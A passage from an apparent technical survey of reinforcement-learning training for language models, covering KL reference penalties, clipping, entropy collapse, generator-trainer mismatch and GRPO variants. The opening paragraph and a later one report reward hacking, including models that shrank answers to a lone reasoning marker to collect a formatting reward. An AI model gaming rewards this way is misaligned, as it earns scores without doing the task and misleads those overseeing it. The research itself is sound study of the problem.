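Evidence that the penalty prevents reward hacking is mixed. When *UniGRPO* (2026) trained an image generator without the penalty, scores were high but the images got worse. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the penalty and with it at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward.

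A strong penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising $\beta$ to 0.3 reduced mean accuracy over ten seeds from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Training had been making reward hacking rarer, and the penalty stopped that too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits how good the new policy can become. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically resetting the reference policy to a more recent one worked better than weakening the penalty.

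Language models seem to forget more the further training moves them from the original model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models further on math problems and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. It also found that on-policy reinforcement learning reaches the same accuracy with a smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. On-policy training may therefore reduce forgetting somewhat, even without a penalty on divergence.

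In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026), RLHF with a clipped method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 59.6 to 47.0 with the reference penalty and to 44.1 without it. Keeping the penalty but replacing the clip with a smoother limit on each update gave a score of 55.6. In this test, changing the update limit preserved more of the model's earlier behavior than adding the reference penalty did.

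Many recipes for training reasoning models weaken or drop the penalty. A program that checks the final answer to a math problem is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less reward hacking to prevent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that the penalty also hinders useful learning, because it pulls the model back even when the model is becoming more confident in correct steps. The penalty also requires running a reference model, which takes extra memory and computation, and *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found no consistent gain from the penalty in visual reasoning. *KairosVL* (2026) got its best results by keeping the penalty while the model learned to interpret time series and dropping it while the model learned to reason about them.

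Without the reference penalty, only the update rule limits how far the model changes. Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with each of ten algorithms, all without the penalty. GRPO and three related methods collapsed partway through training.

### Large ratios and rare tokens

Liu and colleagues attribute these collapses to the probability ratio. PPO leaves a token unclipped when its advantage is negative but its probability has risen. The token's gradient is proportional to its ratio, so a ratio of 10 makes the correction ten times stronger than a ratio of 1 would. In their experiment, either capping these ratios at 3 or adding a KL penalty toward the previous policy kept GRPO stable.

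Some form of clipping was still useful. Two methods without ratios or clipping had stable training curves, but the models' answers became extremely short. Some answers contained only the marker that opens the model's reasoning, which was enough to earn a small reward for correct formatting.

The clip also works poorly with large vocabularies because, as in robot control, it limits relative changes in probability, and most of a language model's possible tokens are rare. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares raising one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 with lowering another's from 0.99 to 0.80. The first change moves only about 1 percent of the total probability, but its ratio of 100 is far outside the clip range. The second moves 19 percent, but its ratio of 0.81 is still inside a clip range of 0.2.

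The same researchers tested stability on 1,460 math problems that the initial model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. In one of these methods, the researchers then blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5 percent of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a few large changes can cause a collapse even when the average change looks harmless.

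### Why punishing errors can narrow the policy

Entropy collapse also occurs in language models, and negative feedback can contribute to it. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the second one leads to a wrong answer. A gradient step that makes the second token less likely, with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the three scores, changes the probabilities to about 81, 11 and 8 percent. The third token also becomes less likely, even though it received no negative feedback. Many such steps can make a valid alternative so rare that the model never samples it again.

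Wang, Li and colleagues gave a math model the correct solutions to 1,000 problems, one token at a time. The next token in the solution was the model's first choice 84 percent of the time and among its top eight choices 97 percent of the time. They conclude that a policy reduced to its first choices would lose about 16 percent of valid steps. That estimate is probably too high, because when the model's first choice differed from the solution, it may have been equally valid.

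Loosening the clip for rare tokens can help, but the effect depends on which limit is removed. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, removing only the lower limit for tokens with probabilities below 10 percent sped up early learning but later led to entropy collapse. Removing only the upper limit preserved entropy but did little to speed up learning, and removing both limits worked best.

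### Mismatch between generator and trainer

Language model developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and do calculations in a different order. The training program may give a token a probability of 0.30 where the generating program gave it 0.31. The data then come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even before the first update.

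The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and the effect spreads through the later layers.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of mismatch by building a generator whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's. It used REINFORCE so that old data and clipping could not affect the result. With an ordinary generator, a 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps before its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching generator, the reward reached 0.753. Only the generator differed, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make training collapse.

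The researchers then trained a smaller model with GRPO, which uses the old probability of each token to compute its ratio. The reward stayed around 0.93 with the matching generator. With the ordinary generator, it fell to almost zero when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 when GRPO used the generator's own values. Runs with two other seeds supported this conclusion. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the measured KL divergence looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

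The obvious correction is to weight each token by the mismatch ratio, the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. But a few tokens have enormous ratios. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that on one mixture-of-experts model, exact correction raised the upper bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold. They instead cap the ratio at

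$$1 + \lambda(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. In their tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five math benchmarks.

Results for simpler caps conflict. In the zero-mismatch study, using a fixed cap and discarding answers with a large total mismatch worked well, with results close to those with the matching generator. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, fixed caps alone led to earlier collapse. Discarding whole answers may explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two setups directly.

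Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision in the final layer of both programs, the estimated ceiling on the model's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as partly a result of unstable training. Its method lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which stabilized training and kept the mismatch small. Both explanations can be true, because a small mismatch can distort updates, which can then increase the mismatch.

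### Do any of the remedies stand out?

Researchers have proposed many variants of GRPO. *What Broke & Why* sorts them by which of five parts of the algorithm they change, and most change only one or two. These four address the failures above in different ways:

| Method | Change to the update | Result in its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| CPGD | Uses the logarithm of the ratio, so that large ratios don't enlarge the gradient, and penalizes distance from the previous policy | Stable where GRPO collapsed |
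| CFPO | Replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty | About as accurate as GRPO, and stable with more reuse of each batch |
| DPPO | Blocks updates by the change in probability instead of the ratio | More stable than GRPO and faster to improve in five large experiments |
| APO | After an error, raises the probability of other tokens that the reference model considered likely | Up to 6 percent better first-try accuracy than methods with a KL penalty |

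CFPO applies Simple Policy Optimization, the quadratic penalty described earlier for robots, to language models. Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 models to compare it with GRPO. In most setups, GRPO became unstable when it used each batch about eight times and collapsed completely by 16. There is good evidence that CFPO is stable, but it was at most slightly more accurate than GRPO.

DPPO is the method from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method called RIPO, which widens the clip range for rare tokens. It allows a token's probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.024 in one update, compared with 0.012 under the usual clip. In a later paper, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, the same group compared several divergence measures and found that the choice strongly affected the results.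 The best version used KL divergence and scored 50 percent higher in math than the standard clip. This result supports divergence-based limits but is not an independent test.

The largest independent comparison covers other methods. In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO, which raises GRPO's upper clip limit, with GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient. GSPO and CISPO both clearly outperformed DAPO, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training. But CISPO collapsed in the 1,460-problem test. Khatri and colleagues combined CISPO with 32-bit precision in their final recipe, which may partly explain why it stayed stable in their longest run.

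No independent comparison so far favors any of the four methods in the table. Small leads also warrant caution because results vary between random seeds. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a GRPO variant had higher first-try accuracy than GRPO with one seed (8.6 percent versus 7.6 percent) but slightly lower accuracy with two others.

### What carries over from robots

Results from language model training support several conclusions from robot control. Repeated steps on one batch need some limit on how much they change the policy, clipping provides only part of that limit, and software details can determine whether a run succeeds.

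A robot policy usually starts with random weights, so a bad update early in training can do little damage. A language model starts with broad skills from pretraining, and training on math can damage skills that the math reward does not measure. A fixed reference policy therefore makes more sense for a language model than for a robot trained from scratch. The closest robot example is the drone that kept its simulation critic while it learned in flight, so that it would not lose the ability to perform large maneuvers.

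The size of the action set also affects which limits on updates are practical. The KL divergence between two Gaussian motor commands can be computed from their means and spreads. For a language model, the calculation requires storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in every answer. DPPO avoids this by treating all tokens other than the sampled one as a single category. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

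Rewards have a simpler structure in many language tasks. An answer may run to thousands of tokens, but it gets a single score, and the model can easily write several answers to the same prompt. This suits GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the group's average. By contrast, undiscounted whole-episode returns failed on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, where each return mixes the effects of a thousand movements.

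Closed-loop stability has no direct counterpart when a model writes a single answer, because no machine has to return to a target. The gap between simulated and real robots does have a counterpart. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) points out that users receive text from the program that generates answers, not the one that trains the model. Training can therefore improve the training program's version of the model without improving the text users see as much.
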